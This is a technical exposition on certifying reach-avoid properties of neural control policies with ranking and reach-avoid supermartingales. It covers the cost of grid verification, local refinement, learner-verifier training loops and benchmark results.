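*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit margin for properties that hold with probability 1. A value function is the expected discounted reward that reinforcement learning estimates for a policy. If the reward is 1 at each step in the target and 0 elsewhere, and the system never leaves the target once it enters, then 1/(1−γ) minus the value function is a ranking supermartingale, where γ is the discount factor. If the expected time to the target is at most H from every starting state, this certificate falls by at least (1−γ)·γ^(H−1) per step. For H = 100 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.0037, while the certificate's values range up to 100. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on finite grid worlds. Their theorem also covers continuous state spaces, but a Lipschitz-based verifier would still need a bound on the slope of the value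 function, which the theorem does not provide.

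## The cost of verification and how bounds affect it

The verifier bounds the certificate's expected next value at the centre of each cell. A larger constant K requires more cells, and the number of cells grows faster with K when the state space has more dimensions. Together, K and the dimension determine whether a tighter Lipschitz bound is worth the time it takes to compute.

### Counting the cells of a uniform grid

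Take a cube-shaped state space with d dimensions and sides of length a. A cell with mesh size τ extends τ/d from its centre along each coordinate, so it is 2τ/d wide. Covering the cube takes

(a·d/(2τ))^d

cells, with the number per side rounded up. Let the margin m(x) be the amount by which the certificate falls in expectation from state x, and let m₀ be the smallest margin over all the states that the verifier has to check. The test requires τK to be below the margin, so τ can be at most about m₀/K. The number of cells is then about

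(a·d·K/(2m₀))^d.

Halving K divides the work by about 2^d, which is 4 in two dimensions, 8 in three and 16 in four. The reduction is slightly smaller in practice because the cell's minimum V_LB also takes up part of the margin, regardless of K. In the running example, halving K reduces the grid from 122 cells to 64.

If a verifier measures distances in the Euclidean norm, the relevant distance is half the diagonal of a cell. The grid formulas of Preciado and of Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use this distance, which replaces d by √d inside the bracket. With the same constant, a four-dimensional grid would need one sixteenth as many cells. However, the Euclidean constant can be larger, as explained earlier, which may cancel this reduction.

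Badings and colleagues start with a mesh size of 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.04 in three and 0.06 in four. The table shows the resulting grids. The last column is the number of cells times the number of noise cells, assuming the default of 144 for the drone. This product is an upper limit, since cells inside the target need no expected value.

| Benchmark | Side | Mesh size | Cells | Cells at mesh size 0.01 | Noise boxes to evaluate |
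|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2D) | 3 | 0.01 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 13 million |
| Pendulum (2D) | 1.4 | 0.01 | 19,600 | 19,600 | 2.8 million |
| Collision avoidance (2D) | 2 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 23 million |
| Triple integrator (3D) | 2 | 0.04 | about 422,000 | 27 million | 91 million |
| Drone (4D) | 1 | 0.06 | about 1.3 million | 1.6 billion | 190 million |

The starting meshes get coarser as the dimension rises because a mesh size of 0.01 would take too much computation in four dimensions, but they are often too coarse to finish the proof. For the hard layout of the linear system at ρ = 0.999999, the average Lipschitz bounds in the paper give K ≈ 1,400. At a mesh size of 0.01, a cell could pass only if the logRASM fell by more than 14 in one step, but its initial and unsafe levels differ by only 13.8. At 0.001 the required fall is 1.4, but a uniform grid that fine has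 nine million cells and 1.3 billion noise boxes.

Adding processors can shorten the running time on a given grid, but no realistic number of them can make up for the growth in cells as the dimension increases. For a cube of side 2 at a mesh size of 0.01, going from two dimensions to four multiplies the number of cells by 640,000. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) describes a similar check as scalable to any degree because each point can be checked independently, but this is true only of the running time on a given grid.

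### Dividing the margin between state cells and noise cells

The number of noise cells also grows exponentially with the number of noise coordinates, p. With k intervals per coordinate, each state cell needs k^p evaluations. Badings and colleagues use six intervals per coordinate for the triple integrator, which gives 216 noise cells in three dimensions. Twelve intervals would give 1,728.

Fewer noise cells make the upper bound on the expected value looser, and this error uses up part of the margin. The state cells must then be smaller. Suppose the error is proportional to 1/k and takes a share s of the margin. The total work is proportional to

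1/(s^p·(1−s)^d),

which is smallest at s = p/(p+d). With as many noise coordinates as state coordinates, the cheapest choice is to let the noise cells use half of the margin.

In the running example, this means using a single noise cell, whose error of 0.1 is half the smallest margin of 0.2. The grid then needs 244 state cells and 244 evaluations, compared with 128 state cells and 1,536 evaluations for twelve noise cells. A single noise cell is enough here only because V falls for every value of the noise. If V falls only on average, the verifier needs more noise cells. Badings and colleagues took the figure of 144 from earlier work, so tuning it might save time.

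### Local refinement

A uniform grid uses the smallest cell size everywhere, even where the certificate falls steeply and large cells would do. Local refinement starts with a coarse grid and splits only the cells that fail:

1. The verifier tests every cell of the starting grid and sets aside those that pass.
2. At the centre of each failed cell, it tests the original condition, without the allowance for the rest of the cell. If that fails too, the cell is a hard violation. The centre is then a state where the certificate breaks its own definition, and no finer grid can repair that.
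3. If there is any hard violation, the verifier stops and returns all the failed cells to the learner as counterexamples.
4. Otherwise, every failure is a soft violation: the certificate is valid at the centre, but the cell may be too large. The verifier splits these cells, tests the new ones and repeats from step 2.

A cell that has passed does not need to be tested again when other cells are split, because passing proves the inequality for every state in it. That proof holds until the policy or the certificate changes, so the verifier has to start again after each round of training.

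For the expected decrease condition, the verifier can disprove the certificate in step 2 only if a lower bound on the expected next value exceeds V at the centre minus the required decrease. An upper bound above V at the centre is not enough, because the noise cells may be too coarse. IBP also gives lower bounds, by taking the smallest value of V in each noise cell. Treating a doubtful case as hard keeps the proof sound, but it can send a valid certificate back for retraining.

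Badings and colleagues choose the new cell size from the size of the failure. Let E(x̃) be the computed expectation at the centre, or its logarithmic version for a logRASM. Their suggested mesh size is the larger of

0.8·(V(x̃) − E(x̃))/K and (V_LB(x̃) − E(x̃))/K.

Any mesh size below the second quantity is certain to work for a new cell with the same centre, but it is usually smaller than necessary because V_LB rises towards V(x̃) as the cell shrinks. The first quantity accounts for this rise, and the factor 0.8 leaves some room for neighbouring centres with less margin. Each refinement can shrink the mesh size by at most a factor of 10 in two dimensions, 4 in three and 2 in four, so one cell becomes at most about 100, 64 or 16 new ones. This limit avoids splitting a cell very finely just before a hard violation ends the check.

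In the running example, with mesh size 0.1, the cell from 0.4 to 0.6 has a soft failure, because the expected next value of V from its centre is 0.25, below its current value of 0.5. The two quantities are 0.0119 and 0.0089. Splitting the cell into nine gives a mesh size of 0.0111, which is below 0.0119, and all nine new cells pass.

A poorly chosen mesh size slows verification but does not make the proof unsound, since the verifier tests every new cell. If V_LB(x̃) is far below V(x̃), the formula can give a mesh size no smaller than the current one, so a program should also enforce some reduction. For the initial and safety conditions, Badings and colleagues use a fixed factor, because IBP is tighter than the Lipschitz bound there and the formula would make the cells too small.

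Other programs adapt the cells differently. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains neural certificates for stochastic differential equations, adds cells during training where the loss has stalled above zero. It also merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) starts with layers of cells around the equilibrium, each layer three times as coarse as the one inside it. Five layers in two dimensions take 40 cells, compared with about 59,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. The method splits each failed cell into 3^d smaller ones.

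### The cost as an integral

With ideal refinement, the mesh size near each state x is about m(x)/K. A cell of that size has volume (2m(x)/(dK))^d, so the total number of cells is about

(d/2)^d · ∫ (K/m(x))^d dx,

where the integral runs over the states that the verifier has to check. A uniform grid replaces m(x) by m₀ everywhere. In the running example, the integral gives about 35. The best adapted grid has 40 cells, compared with 122 for the uniform one.

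Mulagaleti and Del Prete measured a similar saving on a two-dimensional system without noise. Their certificate is a control barrier function h, which is negative inside a safe set that the system must never leave. The proof allows h to rise towards zero by a fraction of its distance from zero at each step, so states deep inside the set have more slack. They divide the set into bands by the value of h and sample each band only as densely as its slack requires. With 32 bands, they needed 273,676 samples instead of 2,788,210. Their example is not a complete proof, because they estimated the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics by sampling pairs of states, which they acknowledge gives only a lower bound.

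How much refinement helps depends on where the margin is small. Suppose it grows in proportion to the distance from the place where it is smallest:

| Where the margin is close to m₀ | Cells grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Around a single state | K^d·log(1/m₀) |
| Along a surface, such as the edge of the target | K^d/m₀^(d−1), or K·log(1/m₀) if d = 1 |
| Throughout the state space | K^d/m₀^d |

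In the last case, refinement saves no computation. Training can push certificates toward this case because the loss function does not reward a decrease beyond a fixed amount. The factor K^d remains in all three cases. Refinement reduces the extra computation caused by a few difficult states, but not the extra computation caused by a loose bound.

The expected decrease condition applies only where V is below 1/(1−ρ). The verifier tests every cell that may contain a state below this level, so it does not need to trace the region's boundary. Tracing the boundary accurately would take a lot of computation in high dimensions. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) proves that, apart from sets of maximisers or minimisers, the set where a continuous function takes a given value has at least d−1 dimensions.

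### What any method of this kind must pay

Could a cleverer choice of points do much better than local refinement? A theorem about optimisation largely rules this out. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, consider a program that has to find a point where a function g is within ε of its maximum and prove that it has done so. The program can evaluate g at points of its choice and knows a Lipschitz bound L, but has no other information. They show that the smallest possible number of evaluations is proportional to

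∫ dx/(max g − g(x) + ε)^d,

up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on L and d. The proof that an answer is good can cost far more than the answer itself. If g is constant, the first evaluation finds a maximiser, but ruling out a higher bump elsewhere takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations.

To apply this to a certificate, let g(x) = −m(x), the expected change in V. The decrease condition holds if the maximum of g, which is −m₀, is below zero. Proving this means bounding the maximum with an error smaller than m₀. With ε = m₀, the denominator in the integral becomes m(x)^d, so the theorem gives the same integral as local refinement.

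The reason is easiest to see directly. Suppose the verifier knows V exactly, and the expected next value has Lipschitz constant L*, while the verifier knows only the bound K. Suppose also that it has evaluated no point within a distance r of some state x. Add to the expected next value a cone-shaped bump centred on x, with height (K − L*)·r and radius r. The new function still satisfies the bound K and has the same values at all the evaluated points, so the verifier cannot distinguish it from the original. If the bump is at least as high as m(x), the new function violates the decrease condition. A sound verifier must therefore evaluate a point within a distance

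m(x)/(K − L*)

of every state x it has to check. In the running example, K is 16.875 and L* is 0.5 in the region that matters. Covering that region takes about 34 evaluations, so the adapted grid with 40 cells is close to the best possible for this K.

When K equals L*, there is no room for a bump and the lower bound vanishes. For example, if the margin on a ball shrinks from the centre to the edge at the fastest rate the bound allows, one evaluation at the centre proves the inequality throughout the ball. Bachoc and colleagues construct an optimisation problem in two or more dimensions where two evaluations suffice. They regard the case K = L* as a curiosity because in practice one rarely knows the exact Lipschitz constant of an unknown function.

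The theorem applies only to proving that a certificate is valid, since a single evaluation at a hard violation can disprove one. It also covers only methods that use function values and a Lipschitz bound. Knowing the function exactly does not help such a method, because its proof must hold for every function that fits the evaluated points. The theorem does not apply to a verifier that uses the neural network's weights to bound its output over a whole cell, because that verifier has more information.

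Accepting a small chance of error does not remove the exponential growth either. Mulagaleti and Del Prete derive how many random samples are needed to establish their condition with a chosen confidence, and this number also grows exponentially with the dimension.

### When a better bound is worth computing

Suppose a check takes time T, and a slower algorithm would reduce K to rK, for some r below 1. Since the number of cells is proportional to K^d, the check would then take about r^d·T. The better bound pays for itself if computing it takes less extra time than

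(1 − r^d)·T.

The table gives this limit for three checks. The two longer ones are illustrative.

| Check with the fast bound | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, 2D | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 minutes, 3D | 2.7 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| 1 hour, 4D | 21 minutes | 35 minutes | 56 minutes |

Checks on the two-dimensional benchmarks typically take 20 seconds, so even a bound that halved K would save time only if it took less than 15 seconds to compute. LipBaB usually needs far longer than that to beat the fast bound at all, so Badings and colleagues are right to prefer the fast bound on these benchmarks. In a long four-dimensional check, the slower bound can be the better choice, since a 10% reduction in K justifies 21 minutes of computation.

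The relevant r is the reduction in K, not in a single network's bound. A 20% reduction in L_V reduces K by 20%, but reducing L_π leaves the L_fx term of K unchanged. In collision avoidance, L_fx is 3 and L_fu·L_π is about 1, so even a policy bound of zero would reduce K by only about a quarter.

For the hard layout of the linear system, LipBaB's final bounds on the certificate and the policy together reduce K to about 55% of its original value, which would shorten a two-dimensional check by 70%. The two bound computations take about 17 minutes when run one after the other, so they save time overall if the check would otherwise take more than 25 minutes.

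The rule assumes that cells account for nearly all of T and that a smaller K leads to fewer cells. If every cell in the starting grid already passes, a better bound saves nothing unless the verifier also starts with a coarser grid. The rule can also undervalue a better bound. When time or memory is limited, a smaller K may allow a check to succeed that otherwise could not finish, which may avoid another round of training.

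### Training rounds and the final check

The rule applies to one bound and one check, but a round of training needs about 1,460 bounds. If a different way of computing them shortens the check that follows by 15 seconds, it saves time overall only if it adds less than about 0.01 seconds per bound.

The verifier can use a slower method than the learner without affecting soundness, because the proof depends only on the verifier's bounds. The learner then targets a larger decrease than the verifier requires, which makes training harder than necessary but leaves more margin in the final check.

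It also makes sense to delay the slow computation. Hard violations do not depend on K, so a better bound cannot fix a certificate that has one. The verifier can first run the check with the fast bound and call the slow algorithm only if all the remaining failures are soft. Cells that passed with the larger K also pass with the smaller one. T in the break-even rule is then the time needed to refine the remaining cells, which the verifier can estimate from their number and suggested mesh sizes.

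A network can also have its Lipschitz bound built in. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses layers that guarantee a chosen bound on the certificate for any weights, so neither the learner nor the verifier has to compute L_V. The verifier repeatedly splits boxes of states and tests many of them at once on a graphics processor. The number of boxes still depends on how large the chosen bound is compared with the margin.

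## Training a policy and certificate, and the results obtained

The verifier can only check a certificate, so a second program, the learner, searches for one by training a neural network, usually adjusting the policy at the same time. The two programs alternate until the verifier accepts a certificate or time runs out. The guarantee depends only on the verifier's last check, so the learner can use random samples, rough estimates and untested heuristics without making the proof unsound.

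### The learner-verifier loop

Chatterjee and colleagues describe the loop as a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique in which each failed attempt supplies data for the next one. For a reach-avoid specification it runs as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an initial policy in simulation.
2. The learner trains the certificate, and usually the policy too, to satisfy the certificate's conditions at a large sample of states.
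3. The verifier computes Lipschitz bounds for both networks and tests every cell, refining the grid where that may help.
4. If every cell passes, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise the verifier adds the failed points to the learner's data, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. If the time limit passes first, the loop returns "Unknown".

Pretraining the policy matters because training two networks at once on several objectives is unstable when the policy starts from random weights. Žikelić and colleagues pretrain with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. Badings and colleagues also use PPO, for 100,000 simulation steps, which takes less than 30 seconds. For their linear system, the training score depends only on the distance from the origin. This score is a reasonable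 proxy for the specification because the target surrounds the origin and the unsafe states lie far from it, but a policy can score well and still violate the specification.

Counterexamples matter because random samples rarely land in small regions where a condition fails. In the implementation by Badings and colleagues, a batch of 4,096 training points contains 3,072 random states and 1,024 counterexamples from the verifier. If a condition fails on 0.01% of the state space, on average only 0.3 of the random states fall in that region, but many of the counterexamples can. The program stores 30,000 counterexamples and replaces half of them after each failed check.

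Chatterjee and colleagues warn that another round of the loop may not produce a better candidate than the previous one. Gradient descent may settle on networks that still violate a condition, and an update that fixes a violation in one region can cause one in another.

### The three loss terms

The learner minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the networks violate the certificate's conditions at the sampled states. For a logRASM, Badings and colleagues add up three terms:

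- Initial loss: the largest value of max(V(x) + 0.1, 0) over the sampled initial states.
- Safety loss: the largest value of max(log(1/(1−ρ)) − V(x) + 0.1, 0) over the sampled unsafe states, divided by log(1/(1−ρ)).
- Decrease loss: the average over the sampled states outside the target of max(log((1/N)·Σᵢ exp V(f(x, π(x), ωᵢ))) − V(x) + τK′ + 0.01, 0), where ω₁, …, ω_N are random noise values.

In most experiments, they multiply the decrease loss by 10 before adding it. The terms for an ordinary RASM have the same form, except that they use the levels 1 and 1/(1−ρ) and omit the logarithm and exponential.

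Each term is zero when its condition holds at the sampled states with a margin set by the constants 0.1 and 0.01. The decrease condition gets the smaller constant because it is the hardest to satisfy. With a larger constant, training might widen the margin at states that already satisfy the condition instead of correcting the violations at states that don't.

The policy appears only in the decrease loss, through the next state f(x, π(x), ω). To improve the policy, the learner differentiates V at the next state with respect to the policy's weights. This requires a formula for the dynamics, whereas PPO needs only a simulator.

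The decrease loss averages violations over the sampled states, so it can be small even when one state has a serious violation. In a batch of 4,096, that state's violation is divided by 4,096. The initial and safety losses avoid this problem by using the worst sampled state, but they still don't account for states outside the sample.

The estimate of the expected value is also rough because it uses only N = 16 noise samples per state. For a logRASM, the estimate is too low on average, because by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of a sample mean is at most the logarithm of the true mean. Sampling can also produce a positive loss for a valid certificate. Žikelić and colleagues prove that if a certificate passes the verifier's tests and both networks meet their Lipschitz targets, the loss tends to zero with probability 1 as N grows.

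A RASM must be nonnegative. Žikelić and colleagues ensure this by applying the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), to the network's output, rather than by adding a loss term. Lechner and colleagues could add a constant to their finished ranking supermartingales, but adding one to a RASM could push it above 1 at the initial states. A logRASM may be negative, so it needs neither softplus nor an added constant.

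### The loss mesh

The verifier requires a larger decrease than the definition of a certificate does, so the learner is trained to produce a larger decrease too. The decrease loss therefore includes a margin τK′, where K′ = K + L_V. As in the older grid test, L_V is added because the learner does not compute cell minima with IBP.

In this formula, τ is the loss mesh, a training parameter separate from the verifier's mesh size. Cells of mesh size τ would be small enough for the verifier if the decrease condition held with the margin τK′ at every state and the verifier's bounds on the expected value were also tight. In practice the loss never quite reaches zero, and some cells must be smaller.

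The hand-built RASM for the running example illustrates the choice of loss mesh. It has K′ = 28.125, and its value falls by at least 0.5|x|. With a loss mesh of 0.001, the required fall is 0.028 + 0.01 = 0.038, which the certificate achieves everywhere outside the target. With a loss mesh of 0.01, the required fall is 0.291, so the decrease loss is positive wherever |x| is between 0.4 and 0.58, and the learner would alter a certificate that is already valid.

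A large loss mesh thus makes training harder, but a network that trains successfully with it has a wide margin, so the final check is quick. A small loss mesh makes training easier but gives the verifier more cells to check. Badings and colleagues found no single good value, so they start at 0.001 for most two-dimensional benchmarks and 0.01 for collision avoidance, and multiply the loss mesh by 0.8 in each iteration. After ten reductions, a run that is still failing therefore trains for about a tenth of the original margin, and the final check takes longer.

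### Penalties on the Lipschitz constant

The margin τK′ already discourages steep networks. At every sampled state where the decrease loss is positive, lowering L_V or L_π lowers the loss. Earlier programs added an explicit penalty as well. The version in the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues is

max(L_V − δ/(τ·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)), 0),

which is zero exactly when τK′ ≤ δ, if K′ uses the single bound L_f for the dynamics. The parameter δ is thus the largest margin that the designer is willing to ask for. (Lechner and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which would penalise flat certificates instead of steep ones.) Žikelić and colleagues penalise the policy and the certificate separately whenever the product bound of either exceeds a chosen target.

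Badings and colleagues treat the policy and certificate networks differently. During pretraining, they penalise the policy if its product bound, L_π, is above 10. K is L_V times the factor L_fx + L_fu·L_π, so a steep policy enlarges K however flat the certificate is. The learner can flatten the policy only slowly, because its learning rate for the policy is a tenth of that for the certificate. The policy's effect on K depends on the system. On the pendulum, where L_fu is 8.4, the factor is about 86 for L_π = 10 and about 6 for the final policies at ρ = 0.999999, whose bounds average 0.47. For collision avoidance, where L_fu is 0.2, the factor is 5 for L_π = 10 and about 4 for the final policies.

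The training loss does not penalise the certificate's Lipschitz bound, because the method's other techniques already lower it and an extra penalty made no substantial difference. A penalty would also need a target value, and a target that is too low can prevent training from converging. On the pendulum, for example, the initial and unsafe sets are 0.3 apart, so any logRASM for ρ = 0.999999 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 46. A target of 40 would contradict the initial and safety conditions.

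Limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant can make the policy worse, because it restricts how sharply the action can change between nearby states. With L_π = 10, the action can change from its minimum of −1 to its maximum of 1 only between states at least 0.2 apart. In the running example without noise, the policy −0.5x brings the state from 1 into the target in two steps, while the flatter policy −0.1x needs nine.

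The learner's loss does not include the reward from pretraining, so the policy may perform worse after the loop. Lechner and colleagues note that their own proposal for training a policy together with its certificate ensures stability but does not try to maximise reward. Badings and colleagues report running times but not the rewards of their policies before and after the loop, so the size of any drop in performance on their benchmarks is unknown.

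### The proof is about the final policy

If the learner changes the policy, the proof applies only to the final policy, and the initial policy may violate the specification. Badings and colleagues refer to policy verification in their paper's title, but they state that their loop in effect solves the synthesis problem of finding some policy that satisfies the specification.

Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the same loop can verify an existing policy, such as a controller already in use, if the learner keeps the policy's weights fixed and trains only the certificate. This is harder than training both, because the learner cannot fix weaknesses in the policy or lower its Lipschitz constant to help the verifier. The loop can also start from a policy known to be unsafe and repair it.

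A timeout is inconclusive. The policy may violate the specification, training may have missed a certificate that exists, or the learner may have found one but the verifier needed more cells than it had time to check. A hard violation rules out only the candidate certificate, so the policy may still satisfy the specification.

A success is a complete proof, no matter how many attempts failed before it. A user can therefore run the loop with many random seeds and keep whichever run succeeds, whereas repeating a statistical test until it passes would undermine its result.

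### The first results

Lechner and colleagues tested the loop on fixed policies in 2021. They trained each policy with PPO and a Lipschitz penalty, then looked for a ranking supermartingale to prove that the system settles in a region around the origin with probability 1. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and the certificates had one.

| System | Loop iterations | Verifier's mesh size | Running time |
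|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2D) | 4 | 0.002 | 559 seconds |
| Pendulum (2D) | 2 | 0.01 | 176 seconds |

Žikelić and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid specifications a year later. They used two hidden layers in each network, tried several thresholds with a three-hour limit, and reported the highest threshold that the method verified. For comparison, they trained ranking supermartingales without regard to safety and rescaled them to be at most 1 on the initial states. The values in the unsafe states then bound the success probability.

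| System | Rescaled ranking supermartingale | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

The comparison supports training explicitly for safety. A bound of 47.9% corresponds to a function whose value in the unsafe states is at least 1.9 times its upper limit in the initial states. For the RASM on the same pendulum task, this ratio was almost 13. Even so, a guarantee of 90% to 93% allows up to one failure in ten runs, which is far too many for a car or a drone.

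### What the logarithm and the tighter bounds contribute

Badings and colleagues raised the verified thresholds to 99.9999% by using logRASMs instead of RASMs and by computing Lipschitz bounds from weighted norms and averaged activations instead of the plain product. To separate the effects, they ran four versions of their program, with both changes, each change alone, and neither. The policy and certificate networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The researchers ran every case with ten random seeds on a workstation with one graphics card, stopped each run after 30 minutes, and counted a case as failed if three or more of its ten runs did not finish.

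The table gives average running times in seconds, without pretraining. A dash marks a failed case.

| Benchmark | Certificate | Lipschitz bound | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999999 | Highest ρ verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | RASM | Product | 88 | 308 | – | 0.999 |
| | RASM | Tighter | 45 | 79 | – | 0.9999 |
| | logRASM | Product | 54 | 52 | 51 | 0.999999 |
| | logRASM | Tighter | 47 | 52 | 42 | 0.999999 |
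| Pendulum | RASM | Product | 721 | – | – | 0.8 |
| | RASM | Tighter | 108 | – | – | 0.9 |
| | logRASM | Product | 226 | 216 | 218 | 0.999999 |
| | logRASM | Tighter | 77 | 85 | 137 | 0.999999 |
| Collision avoidance | RASM | Product | 252 | – | – | 0.8 |
| | RASM | Tighter | 117 | 391 | – | 0.99 |
| | logRASM | Product | 107 | 147 | 227 | 0.999999 |
| | logRASM | Tighter | 69 | 94 | 137 | 0.999999 |
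| Linear system (hard layout) | RASM | Product | – | – | – | None |
| | RASM | Tighter | – | – | – | None |
| | logRASM | Product | 283 | 668 | – | 0.99 |
| | logRASM | Tighter | 103 | 110 | 175 | 0.999999 |

The logarithm makes high thresholds practical to verify. With logRASMs, raising the threshold ρ from 0.8 to 0.999999 leaves the running time unchanged on the ordinary linear system and at most roughly doubles it in the other cases that finish. No version with ordinary RASMs reaches 0.999999 on any benchmark.

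The tighter bounds save time at every threshold. On the pendulum at ρ = 0.8, they cut the time from 721 to 108 seconds, while the logarithm alone cuts it to 226 and both changes together cut it to 77. The tighter bounds make little difference to logRASMs on the ordinary linear system, where logRASMs are already easy to verify. The hard layout needs both changes for any threshold above 0.99.

Better bounds cannot replace the logarithm, as a calculation for the ordinary linear system shows. The initial and unsafe sets are 1.15 apart, so at ρ = 0.999999 a RASM has a Lipschitz constant of at least 870,000. K is at least as large, because L_fx is 1. An earlier section showed that a cell containing an initial state passes only if its mesh size is below 1/K. Covering the initial states alone therefore takes about 15 billion cells, even with a perfect Lipschitz bound. At ρ = 0.9999 the same calculation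 gives 1.5 million cells, and the version with RASMs and tighter bounds finished in 545 seconds on average.

This argument does not explain why ordinary RASMs fail on the hard layout at ρ = 0.8, where a Lipschitz constant of 10 would satisfy the initial and safety conditions. In this layout the certificate also has to fall along a route around the unsafe regions while staying high inside them. The trained networks were much steeper than the initial and safety conditions require. Even the logRASMs at ρ = 0.8 had an average Lipschitz bound of 94, compared with a required minimum of 4. The running times do not show whether the learner or the verifier was the obstacle for the RASMs.

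The baseline, which has neither change, is a reimplementation of Žikelić and colleagues' method, and its failures depend on the 30-minute limit. With three hours, the original program reached 92.1% on the pendulum and 90.4% on collision avoidance, while the baseline reaches at most 80% on either. On the linear system, the baseline reaches 99.9%, compared with the original's 93.3%. All four versions use local refinement and separate bounds for the state and the action, so the table does not measure what those techniques contribute.

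The averages leave out the runs that timed out. On collision avoidance at ρ = 0.8, for example, the full method averages 69 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, although two of the ten runs hit the limit. (The unsafe set printed for this benchmark also contains an error. It would force a logRASM at ρ = 0.8 to have a Lipschitz constant of at least 16, but the trained certificates have a valid upper bound of about 8.)

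### Three and four dimensions

Badings and colleagues ran the same comparison on two three-dimensional systems. On the triple integrator, an enlarged version of the linear system, the full method took between 450 and 525 seconds for every threshold from 0.9 to 0.999999. LogRASMs with product bounds took more than twice as long. RASMs with tighter bounds succeeded at 0.9 but not at 0.99 or above, and the baseline failed at all these thresholds.

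The second system is a robot that moves in a plane around obstacles. Only the full method verified any threshold for this system, taking about 300 seconds for thresholds up to 0.99 and 400 seconds for 0.9999. It failed at 0.999999. The paper states that the method verifies the highest thresholds within ten minutes, which is true for the triple integrator but not for the robot.

The experiments on a four-dimensional drone are only preliminary. The method verified thresholds up to 0.9999 in 5 of 10 runs within 90 minutes, three times the usual time limit. This would still count as a failure by the standard of the other experiments. The method may be useful in practice because one successful run is enough, provided that the verifier did not use the invalid bound L_fu printed for the drone.

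The task takes one to three minutes in two dimensions but up to an hour and a half in four, where it fails half of the time. This is consistent with the number of cells growing exponentially with dimension, although the benchmarks also differ in their dynamics and obstacles.

### Policies from other training algorithms

In the experiments above, pretraining had already pushed the policies towards low Lipschitz bounds. To test how much the loop depends on this, Badings and colleagues started it from policies trained without a Lipschitz penalty. They trained these policies with four other reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C) from a standard software library, for 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps. They then ran the loop on the four two-dimensional benchmarks with a threshold of 0.999999.

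The experiments used two settings of the learner's loss. The first weights the decrease loss by 10 and uses a loss mesh of 0.0005. With this setting, verification succeeded for every policy type on both layouts of the linear system but failed in 5 of the 12 pendulum cases. The second weights the decrease loss by 0.1 and uses a loss mesh of 0.001. With this setting, verification succeeded in all the pendulum cases, in roughly 330 to 710 seconds. It failed in 4 of the 48 cases overall, all with policies that TQC or SAC had trained for a million steps.

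Every combination of benchmark, algorithm and training length succeeded under at least one of the two settings. The cap on the policy's Lipschitz bound therefore helps but is not essential. The choice of loss settings matters more, and Badings and colleagues found no setting that works for all benchmarks. Longer pretraining tends to make the loop slightly slower, which they suggest may be because the policies are overtrained to maximise reward.

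These experiments test whether the loop can turn different starting policies into verified ones. They do not show how many starting policies already satisfied the specification, because the learner could change all of them.

### Later work on training

Pretraining with PPO also produces an estimate of the policy's value function, which the loop discards. If the reward is suitable and the policy succeeds with probability 1, the construction by Abate and colleagues turns the value function into a certificate. Training a certificate would then reduce to evaluating the policy and checking the result. Abate and colleagues computed the value functions in their experiments exactly, by solving a system of equations, so it is an open question whether a neural network's estimate would be accurate enough to pass a verifier.

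*Training with Hard Constraints* handles higher-dimensional systems by merging the learner and the verifier. It works in continuous time, where the decrease condition involves derivatives of V at the current state instead of an average over next states, so the noise does not have to be divided into cells. The learner computes interval bounds on every condition over every cell and uses the violations as its loss. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold in every cell and the certificate needs no separate check. The method can train a controller and a certificate together, and gives full guarantees for systems with up to five dimensions.

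For larger systems, up to at least ten dimensions, the same paper gives a weaker guarantee. The learner trains on random states without dividing the space into cells, and fits the weights of the last layer by linear programming. With high confidence, the certificate's conditions then hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. More samples make that part smaller, but the method does not locate it. The supermartingale argument does not apply to runs that pass through states where the conditions fail, so this result, unlike a fully verified certificate, does not prove a reach-avoid probability.

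## Verification methods that do not rely on a global Lipschitz bound

A global Lipschitz bound applies the steepest slope found anywhere in the state space to every cell. Other verifiers bound the certificate's change on each cell separately, or use a different kind of proof instead of a grid.

### Interval bound propagation over whole cells

The verifiers described so far use IBP for the certificate's minimum on a cell and for the noise, but they evaluate the policy only at the cell's centre. A verifier can instead propagate the entire cell through the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. This gives an upper bound on the certificate's expected next value that holds at every state in the cell, so the test can compare this bound with the certificate's minimum on the cell without the allowance τK.

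In the running example, π(x) lies in [−0.3, −0.2] on the cell [0.4, 0.6], so interval arithmetic gives [0.1, 0.4] for x + π(x). The true range is [0.2, 0.3], because x + π(x) = 0.5x. Interval arithmetic adds the largest x to the largest action, although these occur at opposite ends of the cell. The resulting upper bound of 0.4 is not below the minimum of V on the cell, which is also 0.4, so the cell fails even though V falls by at least 0.2 on average from every state in it.

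The computed range is three times too wide, the same factor that the triangle inequality loses in K. The improvement comes from V, because the next states land where V has slope 1 and IBP uses that slope automatically. With twelve noise cells, the check needs 16 cells of equal width, compared with 128 for the global Lipschitz bound. Eight are enough if the cells widen away from the target.

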